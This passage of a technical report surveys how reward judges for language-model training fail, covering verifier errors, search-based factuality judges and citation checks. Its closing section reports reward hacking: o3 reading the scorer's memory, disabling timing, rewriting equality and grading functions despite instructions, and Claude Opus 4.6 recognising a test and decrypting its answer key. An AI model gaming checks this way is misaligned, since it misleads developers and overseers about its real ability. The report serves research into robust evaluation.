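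Δ is the response's log probability under the current policy minus its log probability under a fixed comparison model, and β is a positive constant. If the two models are equally likely to write the response, Δ is 0 and the second factor is 1. As the current policy becomes less likely to write the response, the factor shrinks towards 0, so training doesn't keep lowering the probability of a response that the policy almost never writes.

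In the example, the first factor is 4/16, or 0.25. If no program passes, the factor is 0 and NOPO skips the group. Training only on failures teaches the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead, so without this factor the policy might move from one kind of failure to another.

The next table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved CodeContests problems when allowed one, 16 or 512 attempts. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

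| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO greatly increased the range of problems the policy could eventually solve. But GRPO would be much better for someone who wants one answer, even though it had rewarded wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, NOPO's one-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's.

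These scores don't directly show whether NOPO prevents reward hacking. Lowering the probability of failing responses raises the probability of others, which can include wrong programs that pass. NOPO also gives the model little to learn from when the check catches few errors. On OlympiadBench, NOPO scored within a point of GRPO for both models that Xu, He and colleagues tested.

### What training records can't reveal

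During training, developers can record every response, every verdict and every change to the policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't tell from these records alone which accepted answers are wrong.

Suppose a checker accepts 900 of 1,000 responses, and either all 900 are correct or 400 of them are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the rewards, the updates and the policy's later responses have the same probabilities. An alarm that uses only these records is therefore equally likely to go off in either case, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

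Moya and colleagues extend this to single answers. For any accepted answer and any method of labeling it from the records, there is a possible case in which the label is wrong at least half the time. This holds even if the developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong. For the same reason, no training adjustment based only on the records can be guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing correct ones.

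The proofs assume that the checker never changes, that it accepts every correct answer and that the records contain no other information about correctness. They also assume that any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong is possible, however absurd. A developer who sees a policy answer "{" to every question knows something is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the records. The result rules out only a guarantee, so warning signs such as a sudden jump in reward can still be useful.

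In one experiment, a partial check missed nearly all of a model's errors. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first fine-tuned the model on examples, of which 30% were correct and 30% copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

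They then added audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method pushes the policy away from the wrong answers that the audits find, and removes the part of that push that would change how fast acceptance grows. The share of accepted answers equals the share that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted, so if acceptance keeps growing as before while wrong accepted answers become rarer, correct answers must become more common. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

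The task is simple and has one obvious shortcut, so a few audits can find most of what needs correcting. If a task had many rare shortcuts, auditing a random quarter would miss more of them. Audits used to guide training are also no longer a held-out check, because the policy can learn to satisfy them. Developers who use audits this way need a separate set of correctness labels to measure the result.

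## Judges that look up each factual claim

A judge can use code to count words and convert units, but it needs outside evidence to check the claims in a long factual answer, such as when a lawyer was born or whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. It usually gets this evidence from a search engine. In the experiments below, the policy answered from memory and only the judge had the evidence.

### From a long answer to a score

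Suppose a policy writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes. The judge marks this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into single claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won three Nobel Prizes.
2. A program searches for each claim and collects the top results.
3. A language model reads the results and marks each claim as supported or not. The first two pass. The third fails, because she won two.
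4. A formula combines the marks. The simplest is *factual precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports, which here is two-thirds.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces the procedure through three systems. FActScore (2023) was built for biographies. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects, rewrites vague claims to make sense alone, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm. Its developers left out SAFE's relevance check because it also removed many verifiable claims, so VeriScore gives credit for true statements that don't answer the question.

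All three were designed to evaluate finished models, but speed matters much more in training. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps for all claims in parallel, with 32 GPUs reserved for the judge. Searches also cost money. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark with a similar judge, reports a search cost of about 11 cents per ten responses. At that price, searches for a training run with 256,000 responses would cost about $2,800. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group related claims and reuse evidence across a response.

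### Short answers and irrelevant facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that a policy rewarded only for precision learned to write much shorter answers. An answer with one fact, stated correctly, has the same precision as an answer with 50 facts, all stated correctly, and it is far easier to produce.

Rewarding detail as well creates a different problem. In an early experiment, a policy answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

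Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × 1(answer beats the reference model's answer)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. The last term is μ if a language model rates the answer above one from the reference model (here, the policy before training), and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

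The next table applies the formula to three hypothetical answers about Wildes, with λ and μ both set to 0.1. In this example, only the long answer beats the reference model's answer.

| | Short and safe | Long, about Wildes | Long, about immigration law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported | 4 of 4 | 30 of 39 | 32 of 39 |
| Precision term | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Detail term | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
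| Relevance term | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.15 |

The useful answer ranks last on precision alone. Adding the detail term moves it above the short answer but not above the one about immigration law. Adding the relevance term then moves it to first place. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, so it gives only limited protection against off-topic answers. If 36 of the 39 claims about immigration law were supported, that answer would score 1.26 and still rank first.

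The relevance term also brings back an ordinary model judgement. The original 8-billion-parameter model writes its own answer to the question and then decides, without any evidence from the search, whether the policy's answer is better. This judgement has the weaknesses of any reference-free judge, though the term's low weight limits what a policy can gain by fooling it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also uses a language model to judge relevance in its later reward for factual writing.

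### What each term did in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions. They then trained it on about 4,000 more questions with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

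| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

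The main result is for the model trained with the precision and relevance terms but without the detail term. Its hallucination rate, the share of unsupported claims, fell by 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. Adding the detail term with a small weight increased detail somewhat but slightly lowered precision, and a larger weight pushed the win rate below 50%.

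The irrelevance hack is clear in the second and third rows, where precision rose while GPT-4o came to prefer the original model. The brevity hack does not clearly appear, because the number of supported claims went up when precision was the only reward. This is probably due to the 1 in the denominator, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer with one correct claim earns 0.50 and an answer with 50 correct claims earns 0.98, so the precision term already rewards some detail, as Amatya and colleagues also point out. Answers did get shorter in the fine-tuning stage, when the model imitated its most precise answers and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

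The reward did not use GPT-4o, so the win rate is a useful check on helpfulness. The precision figures are less independent because the reward and the test both use VeriScore, though with different language models. Any error that both versions make would raise both the reward and the test score.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with about a tenth of the training, adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual questions, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell. They had left out the relevance term by mistake, but a second run that included it gave similar results. Because they used so little training, their results don't refute the original.

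They also found that the reward rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but don't address the question. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies. However, other models that wrote long answers had similar or higher rates, so this doesn't show that the trained model learned to add more filler.

### Rewarding only answers with no contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the claim-by-claim score with a single check for whether anything in the answer contradicts the evidence. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one.

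Before training, they searched the web for each question, using an existing answer as the query, and saved up to ten pages. During training, a program picked the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, read them alongside the whole answer. Because it didn't check each claim separately, this judge was two to four times as fast as one based on VeriScore.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on real user questions. In the table, the first two rows are error rates, so lower is better.

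| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The researchers trained a third policy on an ordinary quality score from a judge without search results, and the policy's rate of false claims rose to 65.4%. That judge gave higher scores to more elaborate answers. When the researchers corrected the factual error in one answer, its score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

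"I don't know" receives the full binary reward because it contradicts nothing. The policy learned to give this answer on 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and on 28% of those in GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. It mostly gave it on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Among the PopQA questions it still attempted, accuracy rose from 22% to 40%. When the prompt required a best guess on every question, accuracy was almost unchanged, so training hadn't erased the policy's knowledge.

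It hadn't learned new facts either. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones stayed near nine. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a similar effect in a medical model with 235 billion parameters. Training with a claim-checking reward reduced two measures of hallucination, from 4.7% to 2.5% and from 3.6% to 2.1%, while a capability score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. Tests suggested that the model had mainly learned to avoid claims beyond its existing knowledge. The hallucination measures used a stricter version of the checker from training, so they too are only partly independent of it.

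The comparison with VeriScore isn't quite fair. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the claim score without a relevance term, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that answers get less helpful without one. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps because the policy's general abilities were declining, while the binary run usually lasted 2,000 steps.

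In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, and found almost no difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the average over five benchmarks from 61.5 to about 68. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both changed it by no more than a point. A policy gains little on this score if it cuts false claims but also loses true ones.

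Luo and colleagues got better results by checking claims before training instead of during it. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove from the final answer anything that depended on unreliable steps, and trained the model to imitate the result. This raised the average to 71.8 for Llama and 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. Because the examples were fixed in advance, the policy could not learn what the checker would accept. GPT-5's editing may also explain part of the gain.

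### Why a coarse score may be harder to exploit

Suppose 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, so its precision is 75%. If the policy adds ten safe statements, such as "lawyers advise clients", precision rises to 80% although the answer is no better. *Core* (2024) had already identified this trick, along with repeating a well-known fact in different words. Under the binary reward, the longer answer still earns 0 because it still contains errors. The policy can raise its reward only by removing or correcting all the errors that the judge can find.

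A fine-grained score also contains more noise for training to amplify. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's claim extraction twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. GRPO normally scales rewards by their spread within the group, so eight answers that score between 0.74 and 0.76 still get advantages of ordinary size. If phrasing affects how many claims the extractor finds, the policy learns the phrasing that scores higher. A binary judge would usually give all eight answers the same mark, so the group would have no effect on training.

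Coarseness isn't enough by itself, though. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three other rewards, and all of them lowered the quality of chat answers:

- A binary reward that paid if VeriScore was above 0.5 was still sensitive to style.
- The share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict led the policy to add true but less relevant statements.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge, reading the same evidence, led the policy to write in styles that the judge favoured.

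The reward that worked combined a yes-or-no score with a judgement of the whole answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also compared a yes-or-no reward with one based on the share of supported claims. They found little difference, though the share-based reward did slightly better when they measured accuracy claim by claim.

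A binary reward also favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with four claims is free of errors 81% of the time, but one with 40 claims only 13%. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty to prevent this. In one comparison, the policy collapsed into brief, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001, but not with 0.003. The right weight has to be found by trial, and the judge's reward doesn't show when it is too low.

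Wang, Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty. Their judge had source documents that the policy couldn't see, and it gave a reward of 1 only if the documents supported every claim, minus up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. On LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers, Qwen3-4B went from 22.6 claims per answer to 14.7, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 90% to 97%. The average answer therefore lost about two false claims and six true ones.

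They tried two other ways to bring the detail back. One was a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but it hardly raised the number of claims. The other, a bonus based on the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of any version on all three benchmarks.

### What search cannot settle

The two kinds of reward treat missing evidence differently, as the next table shows.

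| Case | Share of supported claims | No contradiction found |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, no evidence found | Counts as false | Passes |
| False claim, no evidence found | Counts as false | Passes |
| False claim that the sources repeat | Counts as true | Passes |
| Important fact left out | No effect on precision | Passes |

How often a judge finds evidence for true claims depends on where it looks. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

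Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it mostly erred by rejecting good claims. This is less dangerous in training than accepting bad ones, but a policy that loses reward for true, poorly documented facts will still learn to write more about subjects that many web pages cover.

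The binary reward avoids that penalty, but a policy could exploit it because the judge is prompted to pass information that is missing from the documents as long as nothing contradicts it. If nobody has written about a village schoolteacher's childhood, a policy can invent one and still earn full marks. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded questions with fewer than three saved pages, which makes such cases rarer in training. Their final test counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, so widespread invention would have raised the share of false claims, which instead fell. However, the saved pages came from searches based on one existing answer, so they are less likely to expose errors on points that answer didn't raise.

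Neither reward can correct a mistake in its sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a VeriScore-style prompt to instruct the judge to consider whether a site is trustworthy, and to call a claim inconclusive when sources disagree. This helps if at least one source is right. If every page in the results has copied the same wrong date, the judge will accept that date and may reject the correct one.

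Omissions are even harder to handle, because the procedure checks only the claims the policy wrote. An answer about a painkiller can describe its dose and history correctly but leave out a dangerous interaction with alcohol. Every claim would pass, and under the binary judge's prompt, leaving something out is not an error. Counting supported claims doesn't solve this, because the warning about alcohol would count no more than the year the drug went on sale.

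*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a second score for omissions, which compares the answer with a list of relevant facts and gives more weight to the important ones. Such a list works much like a rubric and can be incomplete in the same way.

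## Judges that open the cited sources

When a policy cites its sources, the judge doesn't have to search for evidence. It can open the cited pages and compare them with the text. It can ask four questions about each citation:

- Does the source exist?
- Is it relevant to the sentence that cites it?
- Does it support that sentence?
- Is it reliable?

A short program can check whether a link opens. The tool in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) extracts each cited claim and its link from a report without using a language model, then fetches the page. A reference with no link, such as the name of a court case, is harder to check, because failing to find a source doesn't prove that the policy invented it.

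Once a language model has opened the cited page, it can usually judge from the text whether the page is relevant to a sentence and whether it supports it. A page can be relevant without supporting the sentence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the sentence.

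A judge can't tell from the cited page alone whether the source is reliable. A blog post may support a sentence word for word and still be wrong, and the judge would need evidence from elsewhere to find out. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together.

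### Following a chain of evidence

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions that link many facts. One question starts with an organisation that raises money for three health institutions. It leads through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

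An agent trained only on whether its final answer was right gave this answer without solving most of the question. It found the road and the commission, but guessed in its reasoning that the city might be Ottawa, when it is Kingston, Ontario. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for this shortcut as for a full solution.

Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. The table shows a simplified version applied to the shortcut answer, where E0 stands for the final answer.

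| Statement | Does the shortcut answer meet it? |
|---|---|
| E1 raises money for hospital E2 | No, it names neither |
| E2 moved to the site of a former college in city E3 | No, it names neither |
| A bus depot in E3 gives access to highway E4 | No, it doesn't name the city |
| A scenic section of E4 became a separate road, E5 | Yes, with a citation |
| Oversight of E5 passed to E0 in the early 1970s | Yes, with a citation |

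The scoring has three steps:

1. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, lists the names that the answer gives. A statement fails if any of its names is missing.
2. The judge reads the text that the agent retrieved from its cited pages and decides whether it supports each remaining statement. It considers at most 20 pages, so that the agent can't gain by citing hundreds.
3. A program starts from the final answer and moves between supported statements that share a name. Statements it can't reach don't count.

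The score is the share of statements that pass all three steps, here two-fifths. Suppose the agent added a real charity and a hospital it supports, but didn't mention a city. The first statement would then have names and a citation, but it still wouldn't count because nothing would connect it to the road.

The names don't have to match a private list. The policy has also seen the question and the pages, so the judge's only private information is the correct final answer. The reward uses it as follows:

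reward = C × (0.7 + 0.3 × score ÷ best score in the group)

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent cites it. A correct answer with half the best score in its group earns 0.85.

The next table gives average accuracy on four sets of search questions. GPT-5-Chat, which was not used in the reward, compared the final answers with the correct ones. In the "long" columns, the agent could read and write twice as much text as in training.

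| Training | 4B agent | 4B agent, long | 30B agent | 30B agent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Final answer only | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Final answer and chain of evidence | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

Training that rewarded only the final answer helped at the usual length but not at a longer one. These agents made fewer searches and page visits as training went on, which is consistent with learning to settle for shortcuts. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved, the agent trained on the chain of evidence met an average of 5.2 of about 10 statements, compared with 4.0 for the agent trained on final answers alone.

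Without the third step, the smaller agent's long-run average fell from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the agent learned to find things that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the citation score for wrong answers, the average fell to 27.1%, lower than with no citation score. Checking citations therefore helped when used with the answer key but couldn't replace it.

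People reviewed the judge's work on ten responses and agreed with it on 125 of 128 names and 156 of 164 statements. These are good results, but the ten responses came from an agent that had not yet trained against the judge, and a full training run produces about 54,000.

### Scoring every claim in a report

A research report has no single final answer that could protect the citation score in this way. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write such reports in *DEEPRUBRIC*. Half of the agent's reward came from a rubric and a fifth from citations. They adapted the citation reward from *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research agents.

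The judge gives each claim two marks. *Recall* measures whether the claim has the support it needs, and *precision* measures whether its citation is relevant. The claim's score is 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, relevant source but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
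| Cited, irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, but needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on form. Citations score higher if they point to something the agent retrieved, so the agent gains nothing by inventing references. They also score higher if they are attached to more than a few words, spread through the report and drawn from at least six sources.

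Every claim counts equally, so safe but trivial sentences raise this average just as they raise factual precision. Suppose a report on electric buses makes ten claims, six with full support, two with partial support and two with none. The average is (6 + 2 × 0.67) ÷ 10, or 0.73. Ten more sentences such as "Electric buses run on batteries", each with a sound citation, would raise it to 0.87. Ten uncited phrases that introduce the next topic would have the same effect, because they need no citation.

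The formula allows this trick, though Zhu and colleagues didn't report seeing it in training. It would raise the total reward by only about 0.016, since citations carry a fifth of the weight. But when the other scores in a group are close, a difference that small can determine which response GRPO reinforces.

During reinforcement learning, the agent's citation precision on a test of scientific questions rose from 84% to 92%, and its citation recall from 61% to 72%. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the citation reward, so some of the improvement may come from the rubric or from better searching.

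The rubric measures whether the report contains the important facts, which the citation score does not. Zhu and colleagues wrote each rubric from a collection of documents, and for factual criteria the judge receives the supporting text. To test the rubrics, they replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with false ones. Their rubrics scored the original report above the altered one in 94% of pairs, compared with 87% for rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results.

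### Small judges and large ones

An agent's report may contain dozens of citations, so the judge's price matters. Leung and colleagues compared eight judges on the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, one long report on 25 topics, including black holes and beekeeping, with 624 claim-citation pairs. The researchers altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect.

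Each pair needed two decisions, one on relevance and one on support, for a total of 1,248. Six models voted on each decision. A person reviewed every vote and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the final labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
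| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Cheap judges did about as well as expensive ones. GPT-5-mini was the best on relevance, and the differences on support were small enough to be due to chance. The two leaders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also voted on the labels, which may have raised their scores.

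Leung and colleagues mainly report F1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 for relevance, which is only slightly better than the 0.88 a judge would have scored by accepting every source, since 79% of the sources were relevant.

Judges with similar F1 scores also made different mistakes. On support, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Together, the F1 scores and rejection rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

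Leung and colleagues recommend making the judges less strict, because most of them rejected many well-supported citations and caught at least 86% of every kind of altered claim. That advice is sensible for grading finished reports but riskier for training, because Arunkumar and colleagues found that lenient checkers did more damage than strict ones. The benchmark can't show whether less strict judges would be better for training, because it uses a single document and nobody trained a policy against these judges.

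### Whether training on appearance produces invented references

A judge that doesn't open the cited sources can't tell a real reference from an invented one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether language models invent references because their training rewarded answers that look well sourced or because they can't recall the real source. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model.

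The study used 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none. Naboulsi predicted that if reward caused models to invent sources, they would invent more with further training, and the increase would be largest on the questions with obscure sources.

The test used three open models, each at four stages: as a base model, which has only learned to predict text; after training to imitate example answers; after preference training; and as the final release. Each of the 12 versions answered every question under four prompts, without a search engine. A language model with web search then checked the citations that the bibliographic and legal databases hadn't confirmed.

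On questions with obscure sources, the share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. But it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources, so the more specific prediction failed. It failed again when Naboulsi added three more models.

The prompt had a large effect. The next table shows the share of all answers with an invented reference.

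| | Plain question | Request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the second group's rate to only about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The base models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't show that their citations were reliable. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models Naboulsi added later, invented references in 72% of its answers to the citation prompt even as a base model.

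Naboulsi also built a simple judge that saw only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that rate fell to 52%, so the judge was rewarding the number of citations rather than how scholarly the answer looked.

Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions but can't look up sources may invent some simply because the user asked for them. The timing also counts against the reward explanation, because most of the increase had already appeared after the first stage of further training, in which models imitate examples and no judge gives a reward.

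The exact rates are uncertain too. In a hand check of 150 citations, about a fifth of those the checking process flagged as invented were real, and the process missed about a fifth of the invented ones. Only one person, Naboulsi, labelled the citations.

A direct test would train two copies of a model, one against a judge that counts citations and one against a judge that opens the cited sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for false claims and found them slightly more common when the judge had no search results.

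### What correct citations can hide

A policy can quote selectively. Suppose a review covers 12 trials of a drug, two of which found a benefit. The review fully supports the sentence "Two trials found that the drug works." A judge that reads the whole page could notice the other 10 trials if it is instructed to check context. The judge in Zhu and colleagues' system reads only the snippets that the agent retrieved, which may not mention those trials. Neither judge would find a contrary study that the policy never cited.

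Weak sources also pass the judge's check. In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, about a married couple of Soviet spies, the trained agent found the right answer and cited a page for every link in its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues present this as a full solution, although two of the cited sources are a fan-run wiki and a personal blog. The answer also lists Shanghai under the Americas, and checking it against the statements from the question would not reveal that mistake.

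Attackers can also plant sources. Ding and colleagues describe one such attack, PoisonedRAG, in which a few planted passages changed a system's answers about 90% of the time. The system could then cite a real page that supports its sentence, even though an attacker wrote the page for that purpose.

Poor synthesis is the hardest to catch by checking one citation at a time. Ding and colleagues warn of reports that combine several papers into a claim found in none of them. For example, a report might correctly cite sources for the facts that a city bought electric buses and that more people then took the bus, and conclude that the new buses attracted the passengers. Zhu and colleagues' prompt doesn't require a citation for a summary of claims already cited, so if the judge treats the conclusion as a summary, the conclusion gets full marks. The only safeguard in their reward is the rubric, where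 about two-fifths of the criteria test reasoning rather than facts.

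## When the policy reaches the hidden answer

A reference answer gives the judge an advantage only while the policy can't access it. A policy that can only write text can't search for the answer, but many policies now run programs and browse the web. If the answer is stored somewhere they can reach, such as in a file, in the scoring program's memory or on a website, they can copy it and submit it.

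A policy that copies the hidden answer has only learned to find answer keys, which is useless to someone whose question doesn't have one. The usual measures don't detect this. The judge is accepting correct answers, so its false positive rate doesn't change. The pass rate and accuracy rise together, and a held-out check shows the same improvement if the policy can reach those answers too.

### A result in the scoring program's memory

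METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, described an early example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that does a calculation on a graphics processor as fast as possible. The scoring program had already worked out the correct result to check o3's against. o3's program found that result in the scoring program's memory and returned it without calculating anything. It also switched off a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

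The correct result leaked because o3's code ran in the same program as the scoring code and could read its data. o3's code could also change the scoring code. In other runs, o3 altered the equality test so that its own result would match anything, or replaced the marking function with one that always gave full marks. Hiding the reference answer better would not have prevented those two hacks, but running the scoring code separately would have made all three much harder.

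A model may also be more likely to attack the scoring if it can see how it works. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an earlier o3 version's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could read the whole scoring function. Visibility may not be the only reason, because the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and METR ran the model with different supporting software.

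Asking o3 not to cheat did not remove the need for a barrier. METR added different instructions like this to one task and ran o3 on it 20 times with each. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a hack in most of the runs.

### An encrypted answer key on the web

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it with web search and the ability to run code, using both a single agent and a coordinating agent that divided the work among several others. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected both scores in the model's *System Card* (2026) because an improved check for cheating had found solutions that bypassed the intended search.

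| | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended solutions | 11 (0.87%) | 3 (0.24%) |
| Original score | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Corrected score | 86.57% | 83.73% |

For the multi-agent setup, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, so the score fell by only three questions. For the single agent, Anthropic marked the three solutions wrong without rerunning the questions.

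Nine of the 11 appear to have been ordinary leaks, where the model came across a page that gave the answer away. In the other two, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* (2026), the model suspected that its question came from a test, worked out which one, and recovered the answer key. It then confirmed the answer with a normal search in one run and submitted it directly in the other. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed. In four cases, the model switched from looking for the answer to looking for the test and never gave a usable reply.

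BrowseComp's answers were public in encrypted form, and so was everything needed to decrypt them. Encryption kept the answers out of search results, which protects them from a model that can only search, but a model that can also write and run programs can decrypt them. Anthropic had set no limits on how the model could search, and The Decoder reports that the company doesn't regard the behaviour as a security problem.

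The rate of unintended solutions was almost four times as high with several agents as with one, perhaps because together they make more searches. The comparison is uncertain because the numbers are small and the three single-agent cases exclude any that Anthropic's first check had caught. The percentages cover all unintended solutions, and the two runs that recovered the answer key account for only 0.16% of the questions.

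### What the same leaks would do in training

Both incidents happened in evaluations, so the scores didn't change either model, as they would have in training. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a hard search question. The model searches honestly and fails in seven of them, and finds the answer key in the other. Because that attempt is the only success in its group, it gets the largest possible advantage, and training reinforces all of its steps, including the decision to stop searching and look for the key.

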